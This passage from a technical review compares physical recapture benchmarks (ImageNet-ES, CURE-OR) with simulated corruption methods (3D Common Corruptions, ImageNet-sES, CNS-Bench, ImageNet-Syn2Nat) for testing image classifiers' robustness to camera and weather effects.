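Lens beat automatic exposure by about 26 points on both sets. On the prints, however, it beat one fixed setting by only 1.5 points, so most of its advantage there came from avoiding the camera's poor automatic choice. Baek and colleagues used the labels to pick the fixed setting, which makes it a demanding comparison, but a technician could find a similar setting with a few labelled test shots. The last row counts a picture as correct if any of the 27 captures led to the right answer, so it isn't a realistic target. Having 27 tries per picture raises the networks' average on the screen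 captures above their average on the originals.

Baek and colleagues say that confidence is an imperfect guide because a network can be confident and wrong. It still worked better than four newer scores for recognising unfamiliar pictures. With ResNet-18 on the screen captures, choosing by confidence gave 73.8 per cent accuracy, while the best of the four gave 53.4. Taking all 27 shots needs 2.4 seconds. Taking only the 18 fastest needs 0.16 seconds, but on prints it lowers ResNet-18's accuracy from 34.6 to 25.1 per cent, still well above the 13.1 under automatic exposure.

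On the prints, the hardened ResNet-50 scored 36.2 per cent under automatic exposure, against 17.6 for the ordinary version. It ranked fifth of the 12 networks on the prints but ninth on the screen captures, so changing the display from television to paper changed the ranking even with the same camera and pictures.

### How the print changes the result

Photographing pictures again isolates the effect of the camera only if the printed copies are good. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the copy matters. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures, chosen at random, and photographed them with a Sony camera at five light levels and the same 27 manual settings. Because the original team hadn't published its print files, they reconstructed the procedure from its description.

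They printed the pictures in two sizes. In the first, every pixel became one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide was only about 2 centimetres across. In the second, each picture was about 13 centimetres wide. They photographed both sizes with a wide view and then zoomed in. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the same 20 pictures.

| Captures | Automatic exposure, 12 networks | Lens, 12 networks | Automatic exposure, ordinary ResNet-50 | Automatic exposure, hardened ResNet-50 |
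|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 20.0 | 64.3 |
| Small print, zoomed | 60.9 | 59.5 | 30.0 | 61.0 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6 | 87.0 | 71.3 | 71.7 |

Changing only the print size and zoom raised average accuracy under automatic exposure from 54 to 88 per cent. The original captures in ImageNet-ES Diverse were even harder to classify. Yuan and colleagues describe them as darker and blurrier than their own, and the pictures in them are small, about 278 pixels wide in a 500-pixel-wide file. They suggest that the large white page around each picture may have led the camera to underexpose it, but they couldn't check this without the uncropped captures. A dark room probably has the opposite effect on a picture on a screen, leading the camera to overexpose it.

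The large advantage of Lens over automatic exposure disappeared in all four new setups. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a result from one recapture procedure may not hold for another. The new setups still leave room for better camera control, since networks scored between 79 and 96 per cent with the best setting for each picture, though each network again had 27 tries per picture.

Their results for individual networks also bear on the dispute over hardening. DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy by 44 points with the small print and wide view, but by only 1 point with the large print. With only twenty pictures, each one accounts for 5 points, so the first gain is equivalent to about nine pictures and the second is indistinguishable from zero. A researcher who tested only one print size would have concluded either that hardening helps enormously with real captures or that it doesn't help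 at all. The simplest explanation is that the large prints degraded the images too little for hardening to matter, and that ResNet-50's remaining errors have other causes.

Yuan and colleagues also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) against black cloth under three kinds of lighting. Averaged over the 12 networks, accuracy was 62.5 per cent with automatic exposure and 51.4 per cent with Lens. Each network classified only 12 scenes, so a single scene changes its accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, and the results can't be used to rank the networks. Lens may be picking captures that a network classifies confidently but wrongly, since choosing among 288 settings gave it more chances to find one.

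### Real objects in front of several cameras

Temel, Lee and AlRegib (2018) introduced an older dataset, *CURE-OR* ("challenging unreal and real environments for object recognition"), which contains photographs of real objects rather than screens or prints. The photographs were taken with several devices, mostly smartphones. According to the OLIVES Lab data record, the dataset has 1,000,000 images of 100 objects in five orientations and in front of five backgrounds, including a plain white one, a kitchen and an office.

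Most of the million images are copies that a program has altered. The alterations include resizing, underexposure, overexposure, Gaussian blur, low contrast, two kinds of dirty lens, and salt-and-pepper noise, each in colour and in greyscale and mostly at five strengths. Each photograph has 80 versions, including the original, so the collection contains about 12,500 real photographs. That is the number five devices would produce if each photographed every object once in every orientation and background.

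CURE-OR photographs real objects with real devices, but its corruptions are as synthetic as ImageNet-C's. Because it records which device took each picture, which is unknown for most of ImageNet-C, it can show whether a classifier's loss of accuracy under simulated blur depends on the phone or the background. But it can't show whether simulated underexposure resembles real underexposure, because the record lists no deliberately underexposed photographs. *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, studies the effects of background and orientation and tries to estimate the loss of accuracy from changes in a picture's features. It describes the conditions in earlier studies as limited or unrealistic.

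The team could fill the gap by photographing the same 100 objects again with the same phones, at settings two and four times too dark, and comparing each classifier's loss on those pictures with its loss on the simulated underexposure. The phones would photograph the objects directly instead of prints or a television screen, so the pictures would capture the objects' depth and the room light they reflect.

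## Do more realistic simulations work better?

The printed test set of ImageNet-ES Diverse alone took 192,000 captures with one camera in one room, and a researcher with another camera or other objects would have to start again. Simulation avoids most of that work, and several teams have tried to improve on ImageNet-C's simple functions. Kar, Yeo and colleagues took the distance of objects into account in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*. Kim and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate real recaptures and called the result ImageNet-sES. *CNS-Bench* generates new pictures with a text-to-image model. Laugros and colleagues kept simple corruptions but looked for a better mixture, which they named ImageNet-Syn2Nat.

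| Approach | What it models | What it needs | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Common Corruptions | blur, fog and light that depend on the scene's geometry | a depth map, or a 3D scan for some effects | mainly renderings by commercial software |
| ImageNet-sES | the look of each camera setting in one laboratory | 200 pictures and their real captures per setting | real captures from the same laboratory |
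| CNS-Bench | weather and artistic styles at graded strengths | a text-to-image model, trained further for each category and condition | real photographs of ten kinds of object in bad weather |
| ImageNet-Syn2Nat | a balanced variety of simple changes | 40 corruption functions and a network trained on each | real photographs, drawings and artworks, mostly undamaged |

### Adding distance

Kar and colleagues created 20 corruptions. Most need only a picture and a depth map, which gives the distance of each pixel from the camera. To simulate defocus, the program divides the scene into layers by distance, blurs each layer as much as a lens focused on one part of the scene would, and recombines the layers. It simulates fog using the scattering law.

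The program imitates a moving camera by turning the picture into a cloud of points in space and rendering it from several positions along a path. It fills the gaps that open up behind objects and combines the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. To simulate video compression, it makes a short clip with a virtual moving camera, compresses it with H.265 and keeps one frame. Simulating shadows and flash requires a full 3D model of the scene, where rendering software can add new lights.

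ImageNet pictures have no depth maps, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth from each picture with a neural network called MiDaS. To test this, they used scenes with known depth, made 1,280 corrupted pictures with the true depth and again with the estimated depth, and compared one network's errors on the two versions. The errors correlated at 0.90 when the near part of the scene was in focus, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 when the far part was in focus. Estimated depth is therefore a usable substitute, but a weaker one when the focus is far away.

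Their main evidence of realism is a comparison with another simulation. Labelled photographs with real defocus are scarce, so they used Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program, as the reference. They produced 200 pictures with near or far focus in both programs and measured the errors of a network that predicts which way each surface in a picture faces. The errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80, while ImageNet-C's defocus blur agreed with After Effects much less well. The network therefore struggled with roughly the same pictures in both versions, but the test doesn't show that either program matches a real lens, or that several networks would rank in the same order on simulated and real blur.

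Kar and colleagues also trained on their corruptions. They took a surface-direction network trained on a large mixture of datasets and trained one version further on ImageNet-C's corruptions and another on those plus the 3D corruptions. The table shows the errors, which are in degrees in the last row and on a different scale in the others.

| Test pictures | Original network | Trained on ImageNet-C's corruptions | 3D corruptions added |
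|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C's corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3D corruptions | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| Focus blur from After Effects | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| OASIS, real photographs | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Adding 3D corruptions to the training data lowered the error by 9 per cent on 3D corruptions and by 8 per cent on ImageNet-C's corruptions, which ignore depth. Much of the gain may come from the extra variety, since a gain mainly from realistic geometry should be clearly larger on the 3D corruptions. The error on After Effects blur fell by 24 per cent, but the training had included the same kind of focus blur.

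The error rose by one degree on OASIS, the only set of real photographs with published scores. Kar and colleagues use OASIS to test the network on undamaged pictures, and warn that its scores can vary a lot because people labelled only a few points in each picture. They also tried the network on their own photographs and on YouTube videos, but show only example outputs.

Classifiers ranked in broadly the same order on 3D corruptions as on ImageNet-C, with some changes. A network trained on adversarial noise beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only tied with it on the 3D version. Without a third test on labelled photographs with real degradation, nobody can tell which ranking is more useful to a buyer.

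### Learning the look of a camera setting

Kim and colleagues trained a separate CycleGAN, a neural network that converts images from one style to another, for each of the 128 combinations of lighting and camera settings in ImageNet-ES's validation captures. They did not use a model of lenses or sensors.

A CycleGAN contains one network that turns clean pictures into simulated captures and another that turns captures back into clean pictures. Two more networks learn to tell converted pictures from genuine ones, while the converters learn to make this difficult. Training also penalises any difference between a picture and the result of converting it and then converting it back. This pushes the converters to change the brightness and colours but leave the object recognisable. Training doesn't require matched pairs of clean pictures and captures.

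Each CycleGAN trained on 200 pictures, one per category, and their captures. Kim and colleagues then converted each of 800 other pictures with all 128 CycleGANs, producing 102,400 simulated captures. The method still needs 25,600 real captures, a fifth as many as photographing all 1,000 pictures would require.

Kim and colleagues compared the simulated captures with real captures of the same 800 pictures. The FID was 10.57, which they regard as a close match, and LPIPS averaged 0.2286 over the pairs. But using the same pictures in both sets probably lowers the FID regardless of how well the CycleGANs imitate the camera. They report no FID or LPIPS for a simpler simulation, such as making each picture darker or brighter by the right amount, so it's hard to say how much the CycleGANs add.

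Kim and colleagues report inconsistent feature distances. In their text, the simulated captures are 0.92 and 2.34 units from the real ones, while ImageNet-C's corruptions are 16.50 and 17.02 units away. They conclude that the simulation is up to about 18 times closer. According to the captions of the corresponding figure, it is only four to six times closer. In both versions, the simulation is much closer to the real captures than ImageNet-C is.

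Kim and colleagues report that the CycleGAN typically fails by changing the picture too little or by adding colour shifts absent from the real capture. The CycleGANs also work on finished sRGB pictures, with no model of photons, read noise or the ISP. A standard CycleGAN has no random input, so it adds the same grain each time it converts a given picture, whereas a program that simulates noise in the raw image can generate new grain every time. Simulating an ISO setting between those in the training captures would require another CycleGAN and more captures.

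### What the simulated captures achieved

The strongest evidence for ImageNet-sES comes from training. Kim and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning test on ImageNet-ES Diverse, for which they trained 384 CycleGANs. The test replaces half of the training pictures with real or simulated captures. The table shows percentage accuracy on real captures made with settings absent from training.

| Test set and other training changes | No captures in training | Simulated captures | Real captures |
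|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES, crops and flips only | 49.6 | 54.7 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet-ES, with colour changes | 50.0 | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet-ES, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 49.6 | 53.7 | 54.6 |
| ES Diverse, crops and flips only | 12.3 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| ES Diverse, with colour changes | 12.1 | 15.7 | 17.9 |
| ES Diverse, with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 12.5 | 16.7 | 16.9 |

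On ES Diverse, simulated captures raised accuracy by 3.4 to 4.4 points over the network trained without captures, using only crops and flips, and real captures raised it by 4.5 to 5.5. (The paper's text gives the smallest simulated gain as 3.7, but its table lists 3.4.) Simulated captures gave about nine tenths of the average gain from real ones on the screen captures and three quarters on the prints. Kim and colleagues suggest that the more varied conditions are harder for the CycleGANs to learn.

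Despite these gains, the network was still inaccurate, getting more than four out of five ES Diverse pictures wrong even with real captures in training. Simulated pictures can be nearly as good as real ones for training when neither helps much.

Kim and colleagues also applied the CycleGANs, without retraining them, to CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories. No real captures of CIFAR-100 exist, so they tested on its version of ImageNet-C's corruptions. They report a gain of up to 6.0 points, but ordinary colour changes alone account for 5.0 of those. When the other image changes used in training were kept the same, adding the simulated captures improved results by 1.6 points with crops and flips only and by 1.0 with colour changes, but worsened them by 0.9 when DeepAugment and AugMix were also used.

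The paper describes ImageNet-sES as a practical surrogate for testing robustness, but the experiments measure only how useful it is for training. Testing whether results on the simulated captures predict results on the real ones would take little work, since both already exist for the same 800 pictures. Kim and colleagues could run a dozen classifiers on both and see whether the rankings agree after allowing for clean accuracy.

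### Generating the weather

Text-to-image models can add snow that lies on the ground and on the object, rather than falling in front of a finished photograph. *CNS-Bench* uses one such model, the openly available Stable Diffusion. For each category and condition, it trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that pushes the model's output towards, for example, "school bus in heavy snow". Scaling up the adapter's effect makes the snow heavier. *CNS-Bench* switches the adapter off during the first quarter of the generation process, when the model sets the layout, so the bus stays roughly the same as the weather worsens.

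The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet categories and 14 conditions: eight artistic styles, and heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. That makes 1,400 adapters, each taking one to two hours to train. None of the conditions imitates sensor noise, lens blur or compression.

Generated pictures can also fail to show the right object, and a classifier shouldn't be marked down for missing something that isn't there. The team used two other networks to compare each picture with its description and with the version without bad weather, and removed doubtful ones. When people checked the remaining pictures, about 1 per cent didn't show their category.

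To check how realistic the generated weather was, the team used OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs labelled by weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on its ordinary photographs and tested it on the real bad-weather photographs and on generated pictures of the same ten kinds of object. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95 per cent at mild strengths, then dropped, most of all for fog, but even at the strongest settings it remained higher than on the real photographs.

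They suggest that OOD-CV's photographs are harder for other reasons, such as noise, size and image quality. This is plausible, but the generated weather may also be too easy. Photographs taken in a snowstorm have blur and grain as well as snow, and a simulation without the blur and grain would overestimate a classifier's accuracy. Because the comparison uses only one classifier, it also can't show whether tests on generated weather rank classifiers correctly.

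The team also cites training results as support for realism. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of generated and ordinary pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3 to 37.6 per cent and lowered its clean accuracy from 80.2 to 78.1 per cent. But ImageNet-R tests unfamiliar artistic styles, and the team chose the styles in its benchmark with ImageNet-R in mind, so the gain is little evidence that the generated snow or fog is realistic.

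Generated pictures may have a more general weakness as training material. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compared networks trained on real pictures with counterparts trained on generated ones. Under ImageNet-C's shot noise, the ResNet-50 trained on real pictures kept 70 per cent of its clean accuracy (56.3 out of 80.1), while its counterpart kept 12 per cent (5.1 out of 42.9). The paper attributes this to real collections containing some noisy and blurred pictures, whereas generated pictures are almost always clean.

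### Choosing a better mixture

Laugros and colleagues asked which combination of simple corruptions best predicts how much accuracy a classifier loses on unfamiliar real pictures. They began with 40 corruptions and measured how far training on one protects against another. Let *R* be a network's accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its clean accuracy, *m*₁ a network trained on corruption *c*₁, *m*₂ one trained on *c*₂, and *std* one trained on clean pictures only. The overlap is

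$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{std}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{std}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{std}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{std}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose training on blur raises *R* for blur by 0.20, and training on noise raises it by 0.06. The first fraction is then 0.06/0.20 = 0.3. If training on noise raises *R* for noise by 0.30, and training on blur raises it by 0.09, the second fraction is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3, so the overlap is also 0.3. Grouping corruptions with similar patterns of overlap produced six categories, which roughly correspond to shifts and rotations, blurs, lighting, fine grain, colour, and a mixed remainder.

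They then drew 1,000 random benchmarks of each type and compared 21 networks' accuracy losses on them with their losses on five other sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. Among benchmarks with six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the corruptions came from two categories, 0.694 from three and 0.716 from all six. Among benchmarks with 12 corruptions, overrepresenting some categories reduced the average correlation from 0.740 to as little as 0.680.

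Benchmarks with three corruptions from each of the six categories reached a correlation of 0.748, as did ImageNet-Syn2Nat, one such selection of 18. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which tests small changes over a sequence of pictures, reached at most 0.702. On ImageNetV2, however, the two older benchmarks had correlations of at least 0.857, compared with 0.794 for ImageNet-Syn2Nat.

With 21 networks, a correlation of 0.70 is compatible with a true value from about 0.39 to 0.87, so the advantage over ImageNet-C could be due to the choice of networks. The steady rise with the number of categories is more convincing. But sketches have no sensor noise, and nobody selected the other four sets for bad focus or exposure. ImageNet-Syn2Nat may therefore be better than ImageNet-C at predicting how networks handle unfamiliar pictures in general, but no better at predicting how they handle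 pictures taken through a dirty lens.

### Realism or variety?

Some unrealistic training methods have done very well on real pictures. DeepAugment's distortions don't resemble anything a camera produces, yet DeepAugment combined with AugMix gave the lowest error on the blurry photographs that Hendrycks collected from Flickr. Classifiers trained on images darkened with a plain gamma curve also did better on real night photographs than those trained on darkening simulated in the raw image.

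Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on generated pictures, varying the pictures' realism by repainting a growing share in the style of random paintings. For CIFAR-100, repainting half of the pictures made them look less like the originals, raising their FID from 3.3 to 13.1. Yet accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures peaked when 40 to 50 per cent were repainted. Siedel and colleagues suggest that repainting replaces the flawed textures of generated pictures and makes the network rely on shapes.

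The FID scores compare generated pictures with clean ones, so they don't measure how well the generated pictures imitate real damage. The test damage was also all synthetic. The experiment shows that a picture needn't look real to be useful for training, but it doesn't show that realistic noise or blur would be useless.

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) argues that altered training pictures help when at least a small share of them resemble the test damage in a network's internal representation. Methods designed to improve robustness did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C's. If the argument is right, a varied set of strange distortions helps because some of them happen to resemble the real damage, while a realistic simulation imitates it directly. Realistic simulation should then help someone who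 knows which camera will take the pictures, while varied distortions should be the better choice otherwise.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. In the same short training run, simulated captures raised accuracy on real captures by 5.1 points, while colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix together left it unchanged. But the simulated captures differed in strength as well as realism, because they included very dark and very bright pictures. Few experiments hold the variety and strength of the damage constant, which is necessary to tell whether realism itself helps. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that studies with real cameras often lack the standard severity levels that would make them comparable with other tests, which makes matching strength difficult.

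| Comparison | Same variety? | Same strength? | Test on real camera damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real against simulated captures (Kim and colleagues) | yes, the same pictures and settings | roughly, the same settings | yes, from the same laboratory |
| Simulated captures against DeepAugment and AugMix (Kim and colleagues) | no | no | yes, from the same laboratory |
| 3D corruptions added to ImageNet-C's (Kar and colleagues) | no, the 3D version had more kinds | only partly | no scores |
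| Repainted against plain generated pictures (Siedel and colleagues) | no, repainting adds variety | no | no |
| More against fewer categories (Laugros and colleagues) | deliberately varied, with the number of corruptions fixed | not matched | no |
| Step-by-step blur simulation (Rim and colleagues) | yes, the same scenes | yes for the blur, not for noise | yes, but for deblurring |

The comparison of real and simulated captures is well controlled, and it shows that the simulation can replace real captures, but not that a cruder simulation would do worse. Brightness explains most of the differences in accuracy on ImageNet-ES, so a program that only made the training pictures as dark or bright as the 128 settings do might match the CycleGANs, and it would need real captures only to measure brightness. Kim and colleagues didn't test such a program. Their colour changes were random and probably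 covered a much smaller range.

Rim and colleagues provide the best evidence that specific realistic details matter, because they changed one step of the simulation at a time and tested on real blur. Adding noise to simulated blur and averaging light intensities instead of sRGB values both helped. In the work on raw noise, measuring the noise's strength correctly mattered far more than adding finer sensor effects. But both results concern programs that restore pictures, and a classifier may not need the same details.

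### From one camera to another

The more closely a simulator imitates one camera, the more likely a model trained on its images is to learn things that don't apply to other cameras. Rim and colleagues' blur simulation, using a Sony camera's settings, improved results on that camera's pictures but worsened results on pictures from a machine-vision camera.

ImageNet-sES has not been tested this way, because its training and test captures come from the same laboratory. A CycleGAN trained on ImageNet-sES can't separate the effect of a slow shutter from the colours of the television, because every training capture contains both.

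The prints present a greater risk. Averaged over the 27 manual settings and 12 networks, Yuan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 19.8 per cent on the original captures of their 20 pictures and 31.2 to 58.9 per cent on their own captures, depending on print size and zoom. The lighting also differed. A CycleGAN trained on the original captures would therefore learn a degradation that the same nominal settings don't produce in another laboratory.

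In principle, physical simulations are easier to adapt to a new camera, since a user can measure its gain and read noise and enter the two numbers, while a CycleGAN needs a new set of captures for every setting. Kar and colleagues' depth effects don't depend on a particular sensor, but for the same reason they can't reproduce the way a particular phone denoises, sharpens and compresses its pictures.
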